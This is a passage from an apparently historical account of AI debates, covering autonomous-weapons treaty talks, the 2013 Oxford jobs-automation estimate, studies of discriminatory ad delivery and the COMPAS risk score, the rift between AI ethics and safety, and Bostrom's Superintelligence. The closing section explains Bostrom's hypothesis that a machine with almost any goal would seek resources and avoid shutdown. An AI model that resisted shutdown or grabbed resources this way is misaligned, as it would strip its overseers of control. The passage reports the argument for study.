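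The critics are probably right on the most important point. Moving from "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument" took three years, and Russia or the United States can still reject the draft or accept it only if it is non-binding. Pakistan had told the conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would now have to pursue one outside the CCW. They have more support than in 2020, when thirty governments backed a ban and Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a much higher figure, though Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. Some of these states might not follow the campaigners out of the CCW, particularly if the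 new treaty would not include Russia or the United States.

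## The 2013 Oxford estimate of jobs at risk from automation

The Asilomar panel left jobs out of its 2009 report. Two years later, IBM's computer Watson appeared on television and seemed able to do an educated person's work. Over three evenings in February 2011, it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants in the show's history. Watson won $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. It worked from a stored library of text, without an internet connection, and buzzed in only when it had found enough evidence for an answer. It also wrongly answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities.

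Jennings wrote in *Slate* that he and Rutter were the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to the new thinking machines, and that they would not be the last. But winning a quiz was poor evidence that Watson could do a whole job. IBM hoped to sell Watson to hospitals, but a cancer centre in Texas spent about $62 million on a version for its doctors before dropping the project, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

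### Brynjolfsson and McAfee

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT self-published *Race Against the Machine* as an e-book in October 2011, when about 9 per cent of American workers were unemployed. Many economists blamed weak spending after the financial crisis, and some blamed a slowdown in innovation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that innovation was too fast for many workers to keep up.

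McAfee made the argument in a 2012 talk in Boston called "Are droids taking our jobs?", and Brynjolfsson debated the economist Robert Gordon, who expected growth to slow, at the TED conference in February 2013. Their longer book, *The Second Machine Age*, became a bestseller in 2014. In it, they were fairly optimistic about the wealth that computers would create, but more worried about who would get it.

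Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised people to race with machines, not against them. Their favourite example was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and powerful chess programs. The example is less convincing now, because the best programs later improved so much that a human partner added little. American unemployment fell below 5 per cent in 2016 while computers went on improving, so the financial crisis probably explained more of the missing jobs than the two had allowed, though this doesn't weaken their worry about unequal gains.

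### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Neither book estimated how many jobs machines might take. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, tried to estimate this at Oxford, and they thanked Bostrom and several of his colleagues for suggestions. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) noted how quickly ideas about the limits of computers had gone out of date. In 2004, two economists had used turning left against oncoming traffic as an example of a task that programmers could hardly reduce to rules. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves.

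Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace people in routine work, where a programmer can write down the rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had removed that limit, because software could now find patterns in data that nobody could spell out. They expected machines to manage almost any task that did not run into one of three "bottlenecks": perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Their calculation went as follows:

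1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a database of the US Department of Labor. These covered about 97 per cent of American jobs in 2010.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, 37 as automatable and 33 as not. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks of the job, given enough data, and labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.
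3. They described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks. Three were about physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces), two about creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four about dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
4. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give all 702 a probability of being automatable.
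5. They added up the workers in every occupation with a probability above 0.7 and called these jobs high-risk. They came to 47 per cent of employment. Another 19 per cent fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent below 0.3.

The classifier treats each occupation as a point in nine-dimensional space and assumes that nearby points usually have similar labels. It gives each point a score, *f*, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. An occupation very unlike all 70 labelled ones gets a probability near 0.5.

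Frey and Osborne tested the method a hundred times, each time training it on half the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about nine times in ten. That is a good result, but it shows only that the labels followed a pattern in the nine ratings, not that they were right. Taxi drivers, fast-food cooks and accountants were all labelled "automatable", though no equipment of 2013 could do everything those people did.

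| Occupation | Label given by hand | Probability | Risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | Not automatable | 0.0042 | Low |
| Software developers, applications | None | 0.042 | Low |
| Surveyors | Automatable | 0.38 | Medium |
| Interpreters and translators | None | 0.38 | Medium |
| Janitors and cleaners | None | 0.66 | Medium |
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 0.94 | High |
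| Bookkeeping clerks | None | 0.98 | High |
| Telemarketers | None | 0.99 | High |

American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the model sometimes contradicted the labels, as with surveyors and judicial law clerks. Frey and Osborne regarded their labels as fallible and intended the classifier to correct them. But the corrections weren't always improvements. The researchers had been confident that a machine could not replace a waiter, yet the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of automation. The United States had more than two million waiters, so this one reversal added about 1.5 percentage points to the estimated share of US jobs at risk.

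### What the figure did not mean

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might become technically able to do, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their calculation did not consider that a restaurant with low-paid dishwashers may never buy a robot, or that a legislature may keep driverless lorries off the road. The figure describes the jobs of 2010, so it also leaves out new jobs that cheaper goods or new industries might create.

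The estimate includes every job in an occupation above the threshold, whether that occupation's probability is 0.71 or 0.99, and no jobs in occupations below it, so it isn't an average risk. Janitors, at 0.66, fell just below the threshold. There were more than two million of them, so a slightly lower threshold would have made the estimate noticeably higher.

Frey and Osborne gave no target date, only "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They were partly to blame when readers came away expecting mass unemployment, because they suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline and wrote that most workers in transport and logistics, and the bulk of office support staff, were "likely to be substituted by computer capital".

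### Newspapers, banks and governments

In January 2014 *The Economist* reported that jobs were at high risk in 47 per cent of occupational categories. The figure was a share of workers, but the mistake made little difference because about 45 per cent of occupations were also above the threshold. In September 2015 the BBC put a version for British jobs online, where readers could type in their occupation and get a percentage. That percentage looked like a personal forecast, and readers could easily miss the nine ratings and 70 labels behind it.

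The bank Citi took up the work early, becoming a partner in Frey and Osborne's research programme at Oxford and publishing their follow-up, Frey and Osborne (2015), in *Technology at Work*. A second Citi report in 2016 extended the estimates to other countries and put 77 per cent of jobs in China at risk. That figure did not account for differences between Chinese and American workers' tasks, or between their employers' reasons to buy machines.

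Andy Haldane, chief economist of the Bank of England, used a different method in November 2015. He multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by its probability of automation and added up the results, which gave 15 million jobs in Britain and 80 million in the United States. Frey and Osborne had put only about 65 million American jobs in their high-risk group. Haldane called his estimate broad-brush and said these jobs *could* be at risk, but the press ran headlines saying that robots threatened 15 million British jobs.

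In February 2016 President Obama's economic advisers combined the Oxford probabilities with wages and found that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation. By December the White House was estimating that 9 to 47 per cent of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. *The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne 2016) was still a working paper for most of this time, and came out in a journal three years after it had become famous.

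### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The 9 per cent figure came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They objected that Frey and Osborne treated each occupation as a whole that a machine either can or can't do. People with the same job title do different work, and most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate.

Bookkeeping clerks show how the methods differ. One clerk might enter invoices alone all day, while another spends half the week phoning suppliers about missing invoices and explaining the accounts to the owner. Frey and Osborne gave all bookkeeping clerks the same 0.98 probability of automation, so both count as high-risk, along with more than 1.5 million others. In a World Bank blog post, the OECD researchers replied that most of these clerks deal with people face to face, which machines would not soon take over without extraordinary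 cost. They found that only 24 per cent of the clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

Arntz and her colleagues therefore used an international survey that asked individual workers what they did. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities for American occupations varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, then used the result to calculate a probability for each worker. The clerk with the telephone now scored much lower than the clerk with the invoices. Arntz and her colleagues found that an average of 9 per cent of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. The American figure was also 9 per cent.

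Their criticism is right, but the 9 per cent estimate is no more reliable than the 47 per cent one. It still relies on the same 70 labels. And if a clerk phones suppliers only because paper invoices go missing, software that collects invoices automatically removes the phone calls too. A firm can also cut jobs without automating any job completely. If software does half the work of ten clerks, the firm may keep five, or keep all ten and take on more customers. Neither method predicts which it will do. A later OECD paper by Nedelkoska and Quintini, which GeekWire covered, put about 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries at high risk, and 33 per cent in Slovakia.

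David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argued in his 2015 article "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?" that commentators overstate how far machines replace people and overlook how machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. His example was the cash machine. The United States installed hundreds of thousands of them, yet the number of bank tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

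Frey and Osborne had estimated a 0.98 probability that bank tellers' work could be automated. Autor's example supports his argument only up to 2010, because teller numbers have fallen steeply since then as customers moved to banking on their phones. He hadn't claimed that every occupation survives. The history of the cash machine shows that an occupation can grow for decades while a machine takes over its best-known task, and later shrink.

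Frey and Osborne answered their critics in 2018 on the Oxford Martin School's website. They repeated that they had estimated exposure to automation and had not predicted an employment apocalypse. They also objected that the 9 per cent estimate depended partly on workers' personal characteristics, such as education. The objection is fair, because a self-driving lorry threatens a driver's job whether or not the driver has a degree.

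### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Frey and Osborne's estimate covered "a decade or two", and the first decade ended in 2023. The United States had about 136 million jobs on company and government payrolls when their paper came out, and more than 155 million in 2025. This increase refutes the popular version of the estimate, that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear, but not the paper itself, which did not forecast total employment.

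The best evidence of an effect concerns young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of Americans and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it grew by about 10 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 19 per cent is the gap between the two groups, not the fall in employment. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the first would now have 89 and the second 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110.

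Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers seem to have cut back more by hiring fewer beginners than by dismissing people, and the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

It is less certain whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called that diagnosis flawed in a critique of the previous year's version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and remains when they exclude technology firms. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that their payroll sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do. AI probably explains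 part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar drop in hiring in France in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were down 28 per cent from November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That came to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But young people already in those jobs were also leaving them less often, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily had not changed noticeably differently from employment at other firms.

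The 75,000 figure was soon misreported, as the 47 per cent had been. *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (Rahmoune, 2026) carried a headline that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year. The study counted hires that did not happen, and some of the fall in hiring would presumably have come without AI, since hiring also fell in the least exposed occupations.

The evidence from Canada is less alarming. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and the trade dispute with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* adds that Canadian businesses were hiring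 less overall, regardless of exposure to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, June 2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine the total effect on employment, partly because few firms had adopted AI extensively.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up less well than their caution about dates. They expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers with little education, and thought creative and social skills would protect the rest for decades. The French researchers' most exposed occupations include typists, at 0.81 in Frey and Osborne's ranking, but also translators, at 0.38, and journalists, at 0.11. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had cited chat programs that could not pass for human as evidence that social intelligence was hard to automate. Language models could write and converse before robots could cook or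 mend a roof, yet the ranking put restaurant cooks at 0.96 and roofers at 0.90. Frey and Osborne had named handling objects as an obstacle to automation, but their high-risk occupations averaged 36 on manual dexterity, compared with 22 for the low-risk ones.

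## Discrimination by software, from advertisements to criminal risk scores

While Frey and Osborne were estimating what software might do to workers in a decade or two, other researchers were measuring harm it was already doing. Unlike the founders of roboethics, these researchers could identify the people affected.

### Advertisements that suggested an arrest

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a web search for her own name brought up an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records but had no arrest record for her. Searches for three women named Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the same company, although it listed arrest records under all three names.

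Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this was part of a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of the names parents gave mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn, or mostly to white ones, such as Jill. She collected the full names of 2,184 people with those first names from professional web pages and social media. In autumn 2012 she searched for each full name on google.com and on the Reuters news site, where Google also placed advertisements.

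| Instant Checkmate's advertisements | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Number on Reuters | 488 | 638 |
| Share containing the word "arrest" | 60% | 48% |
| Number on Google | 366 | 66 |
| Share suggesting an arrest | 92% | 80% |

Sweeney's best-known result, that a Black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely to get an advertisement suggesting an arrest record, comes from Reuters, where 60 per cent of the company's advertisements for Black-identifying names mentioned arrest, compared with 48 per cent for white-identifying names. The Google results contain a larger difference, in how often the company's advertisements appeared at all, which the percentages mentioning arrest do not show. Sweeney searched 835 Black-identifying names and 1,349 white-identifying ones, and the advertisements appeared about 44 times per hundred Black-identifying names and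 5 times per hundred white-identifying names. There were exceptions. On Reuters, 81 per cent of the company's advertisements for people called Dustin, a mostly white name, mentioned arrest.

She could not say who was responsible. The company's founders told her that they had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. Google's system chose among an advertiser's texts by learning which ones people clicked on most. If the founders were right, the public may have trained the system by clicking on "Arrested?" more often when it appeared beside a Black person's name, without anyone at either company intending it.

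Under a rule of thumb that American regulators use for hiring, an employer may have to answer for discrimination if one group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. Sweeney counted a neutral advertisement as a success and got ratios of 77 per cent on Reuters and 40 per cent on Google. But the rule applies to employers, and an applicant who loses a job because of an advertisement will probably never find out. Sweeney thanked Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

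### Job advertisements for simulated men and women

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used simulated people instead of real names. Their program ran 1,000 separate web browsers to simulate 1,000 users. On the page where Google let users edit their profiles, it set the gender to female for a random half of the browsers and to male for the rest, so this setting was the only systematic difference between the two groups. All the browsers visited the same 100 employment websites, then collected the advertisements that Google placed on the *Times of India* site.

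Datta and his colleagues trained a classifier on the advertisements that 900 of the browsers had received. It predicted the gender setting of the other 100 with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The two advertisements that most strongly indicated a male setting were from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

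That experiment ran in May 2014. When Datta and colleagues repeated it in July, the two advertisements had almost disappeared. They came up 48 times, always for male browsers, which was too few to be statistically significant. Only one of the five experiments on gender gave a significant result. The study is good evidence that one advertiser's campaign reached men far more than women for a while, but it doesn't show that Google generally hid well-paid jobs from women, and the researchers did not claim that it did.

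They could not tell whether the advertiser had asked to target men, Google's software had predicted that men would click, or there was some other cause. They thought it more likely that Google had "lost control over its massive, automated advertising system" than that it had broken its own policies. This loss of control, which was already happening, was much more ordinary than the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared.

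The profile page was also incomplete. After 500 browsers visited websites about drug and alcohol abuse, Google showed them advertisements for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, but the page listed no interests for them.

### How the field formed

Computer scientists had been studying discrimination in data mining since the late 2000s. In 2011 Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed a mathematical definition of fairness, under which a program should treat similar people similarly. The definition does not specify who counts as similar, which is usually what people disagree about.

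In May 2014, a White House review of big data warned that data analysis could undermine civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. The review cited Sweeney's findings and recommended that federal agencies acquire the technical expertise to detect discrimination.

That same year Solon Barocas, who studied the ethics of data mining, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst circulated "Big Data's Disparate Impact", which a law review published in 2016. They explained how a program can discriminate even if nobody wants it to. Suppose an employer trains a program on the records of past staff to pick out good applicants. If managers gave Black employees unfairly poor reviews, the program will learn to avoid applicants like them. Deleting race from the records may not help, because an applicant's address or school can reveal much the same information.

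American law forbids some hiring practices that disproportionately harm one group, even unintentionally, but an employer can defend a practice that serves a real business need. Barocas and Selbst argued that a program that predicts job performance well would often qualify for this defense, even if its accuracy came from past prejudice. So the law offered weak protection in the cases that worried them most.

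Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014, alongside a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. The workshop became annual, and the community around it founded its own conference, now called FAccT, which first met in 2018.

Most people heard of the problem in other ways. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, posted a screenshot showing that Google's photo service had labelled pictures of him and a friend "Gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. When *Wired* tested the service in 2018, it still did not label gorillas, so Google had avoided the mistake by dropping the category. A single screenshot cannot show how often such errors happen, but people could see what was wrong with this one without statistics.

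### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, made the subject famous. It opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when the child's mother objected. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. A program rated Borden a high risk and Prater a low one. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

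The company Northpointe sold the program, COMPAS, to courts and prisons. It produced scores from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from records. None of the questions was about race, but one was about whether a parent had ever been in jail or prison. Northpointe kept secret how it calculated the scores.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The program was right about 61 per cent of the time and was similarly accurate overall for Black and white defendants, but its errors differed between the two groups. Among those who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0 per cent of Black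 defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk.

The scores affected sentencing. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and a plea deal would have sent him to the county jail for a year. A Wisconsin judge rejected the deal and, citing Zilly's scores, gave him two years in state prison. At the appeal Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

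The foreign press soon covered the story, as in The Independent's *Criminal justice software algorithm used across the US is biased*. ProPublica explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) and released its data, which let critics check its work. One critic found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom it had not followed for a full two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculated that this had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake made little difference to the two error rates, so the racial comparison still held.

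### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, denied that the score was biased. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the journalists chose statistics that ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffended. Northpointe preferred to measure how many of the defendants flagged as higher risk reoffended. On ProPublica's figures, about 63 per cent of the flagged Black defendants and about 59 per cent of the flagged white defendants did, so a flag indicated a roughly equal likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

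ProPublica had started with the people who stayed out of trouble and asked how many of them the program had flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a program generally can't treat two groups equally on both questions if they reoffend at different rates. Her proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the program doesn't flag. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

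Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, making it equally good for both by Northpointe's measure, and misses 35 per cent of the reoffenders in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders the program flags (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone it flags, if 60% of them reoffend | 542 | 433 |
| People it flags wrongly | 217 | 173 |
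| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The calculation does not depend on race or on how the program works, and it would apply equally to a judge who sorted defendants by instinct. Group A has more reoffenders, so the program flags more of its members and makes more mistakes in doing so. Group A also has fewer members who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

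In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones reoffended, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable as long as flagged defendants in both groups were equally likely to reoffend. Some critics had said that ProPublica should have counted only higher scores as risky, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cutoff too. Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time.

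Northpointe could have made the false positive rates equal by requiring a higher score before flagging a Black defendant. But a flag would then have implied a different likelihood of reoffending for each group, and a court might have found the explicit use of race unlawful. A program could avoid the trade-off between equal error rates and flags that mean the same for both groups only if it never flagged anyone wrongly or if the two groups reoffended equally often.

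The choice matters because of how courts use the scores. Suppose a judge gave two years to everyone in the table whom the program flagged and one year to everyone else. Among people who would never reoffend, those in Group A would serve about 53 days more, on average, than those in Group B. If a flag led to a place on a drug treatment programme instead, the same imbalance might benefit Group A. ProPublica's figures show which group the score's mistakes harm more, but they don't prove that Northpointe built it badly.

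Both sides also relied on arrest records. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the gap between 51 and 39 per cent partly reflects differences in policing. A score could then predict arrests better than crime, and neither Northpointe's test nor ProPublica's would reveal the problem.

The courts allowed the practice to continue. A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's score when sentencing him, and Loomis argued that the secret calculation violated his right to due process. Prison Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool* reports that the state's supreme court ruled against him in July 2016 and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The Wisconsin court did require written warnings about the score's limits. Weizenbaum would presumably have objected even to a score that passed every fairness test.

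### Why AI ethics and AI safety grew apart

By 2016 two largely separate groups of researchers were warning the public about AI. Those who studied fairness came mostly from data mining, law and the social sciences. Many of those worried about superintelligence came from philosophy, futurism or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives great weight to future generations. The research agenda of January 2015 covered jobs and privacy as well as superintelligence, but it did not bring the two groups together.

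Fairness researchers also met separately from AI safety researchers, first at their own workshop and then at their own conference. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, found that AI safety still had no independent conference, and that its researchers met at workshops within larger conferences and at talks in specialised laboratories. Leaders of the AI industry and philanthropists concerned with human extinction took an interest in AI safety. Sweeney and Datta's group both had grants from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency.

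These differences reinforced a real disagreement. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, suggest that the two sides differ most basically over how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think it fairly likely will put it ahead of unfair advertisements, while those who think the chance negligible will regard work on preventing it as a waste of money, or as free publicity for companies that want their products to seem powerful.

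The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, but some ethics researchers objected that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. They have also complained that people in AI safety are mostly well-off, highly educated white men who are unlikely to be harmed by biased programs themselves. They say that talk of extinction draws the attention of funders and regulators away from the people who are.

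People in AI safety complain that their critics dismiss the danger without a sound argument and often with insults, such as calling it a fetish or a religion. They say that correcting biased programs while ignoring loss of control could be like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. Some also deny that their side has more money.

The complaint about money is weak for the early years, when the main organisations working on superintelligence had very small budgets, but it became more plausible as their funding grew. The charge of speculation was fair in 2016 but is harder to sustain now that Horvitz's hundred-year study says such risks are emerging. In the critics' favour, Zilly's sentence mattered whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence, and the *Titanic* comparison assumes a catastrophe that they doubt will happen.

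Despite their quarrel, the two groups' problems have much in common. An advertising system optimized for clicks and a risk score that predicts arrests both use something measurable in place of what people care about. Yudkowsky's hypothetical machine that fills the solar system with smiley faces is an example of the same mistake on a much larger scale.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of the links between co-authors joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

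The gap is real, but the second comparison makes it look moderate. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact depends on very few people, since 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps run through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so this is mostly a feature of academic networks. About half the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, which is evidence against the idea of two sealed camps. Bristow and colleagues call the two camps stereotypes, and point out that people in both do not trust companies to regulate themselves and support many of the same rules.

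In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than the rest and tended to see less value in research on human subjects, such as interviews and experiments. Bo and colleagues recruited most participants through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the division may well be wider among researchers who stay away from such meetings.

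## The book Superintelligence and the warnings of 2014

Until 2014, people who worried about superintelligence mostly talked to one another, on blogs and at futurist conferences. That year Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became an unlikely *New York Times* bestseller. It consists largely of definitions, classifications and hedged speculation, and few of its main ideas were new. As Khatchadourian wrote in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a *New Yorker* profile, Bostrom had brought the methods of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. He also had good timing and famous readers. Far more people probably heard the argument in a sentence or two from Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk than read the book.

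### What prepared the way

In 2011 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Tallinn told him that, in his pessimistic moments, he thought he was more likely to die in an accident with AI than of cancer or heart disease. In 2012 the two founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Martin Rees, who had placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe in 2003. Sandberg recalls that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, was instrumental in setting up the centre. Soon after the centre began work, the BBC ran the headline "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied".

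Tallinn liked to cite a precedent from the Manhattan Project. He wrote that six months before the first nuclear test, its scientists prepared a report on whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) called the report probably the first research on existential risk, and wanted AI researchers to do similar research. The comparison is fair as a matter of duty, but nobody has equations for a superintelligence like those the physicists had for the reaction they feared.

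James Barrat, an American documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention* in October 2013. He took the title from Good's remark about the last invention people need to make, and drew on interviews with researchers including Omohundro and Yudkowsky. The book was much easier to read than Bostrom's. NDTV's *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder* put it on an imaginary college syllabus "to scare the students silly". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported that Musk recommended both it and *Superintelligence*.

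In January 2014, Google bought the London company DeepMind, reportedly for half a billion dollars. DeepMind had just shown a program that taught itself to play seven Atari games, with no instruction except to raise its score. It beat all earlier programs at six of them and played three better than people could. Khatchadourian reports that DeepMind agreed to the sale on condition that Google never use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it got closer to general AI.

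This did more to make the subject respectable than another philosophy paper could have, because people trying to build such a machine had asked for supervision in case they succeeded. The supervision was less impressive. Google never published the names of the board's members, and in February 2025 it dropped a later public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom opens with a fable about a flock of sparrows who decide to raise an owl to protect and advise them. They go off to look for an egg, and put off the question of how to tame an owl until they have found one. His argument about machines comes down to five claims:

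1. Machines far more intelligent than people are possible.
2. Once machines reach roughly human ability, the rest of the rise may be fast.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
5. People therefore need to solve the problem of control before they build the machine.

Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

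Bostrom's case that superintelligent machines are possible is mostly physical. In his TED talk of March 2015, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he pointed out that a nerve cell fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals move along nerves at 100 metres a second at most, but can travel through a computer at the speed of light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. These differences don't explain how to write the program, but evolution produced human minds without understanding them. The book also describes several routes to superintelligence, including copying a brain in software, so failure on one would not rule out the others.

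The philosopher John Searle challenged the idea's basic premise in the *New York Review of Books* that October. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) recalls his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle held that all computers similarly understand nothing and want nothing, so they can't want to kill anybody. Bostrom's definition of intelligence offers an answer. As Burden and colleagues explain, he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He didn't require understanding or wanting in Searle's sense, and a chess program can win without either.

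On speed, Bostrom offered a simple equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the well-directed effort that goes into making the machine more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. At first, human engineers supply all the effort. Once the machine does most of the work, the effort grows with the machine's ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, ability grows at a steady rate. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even though the machine is working on itself.

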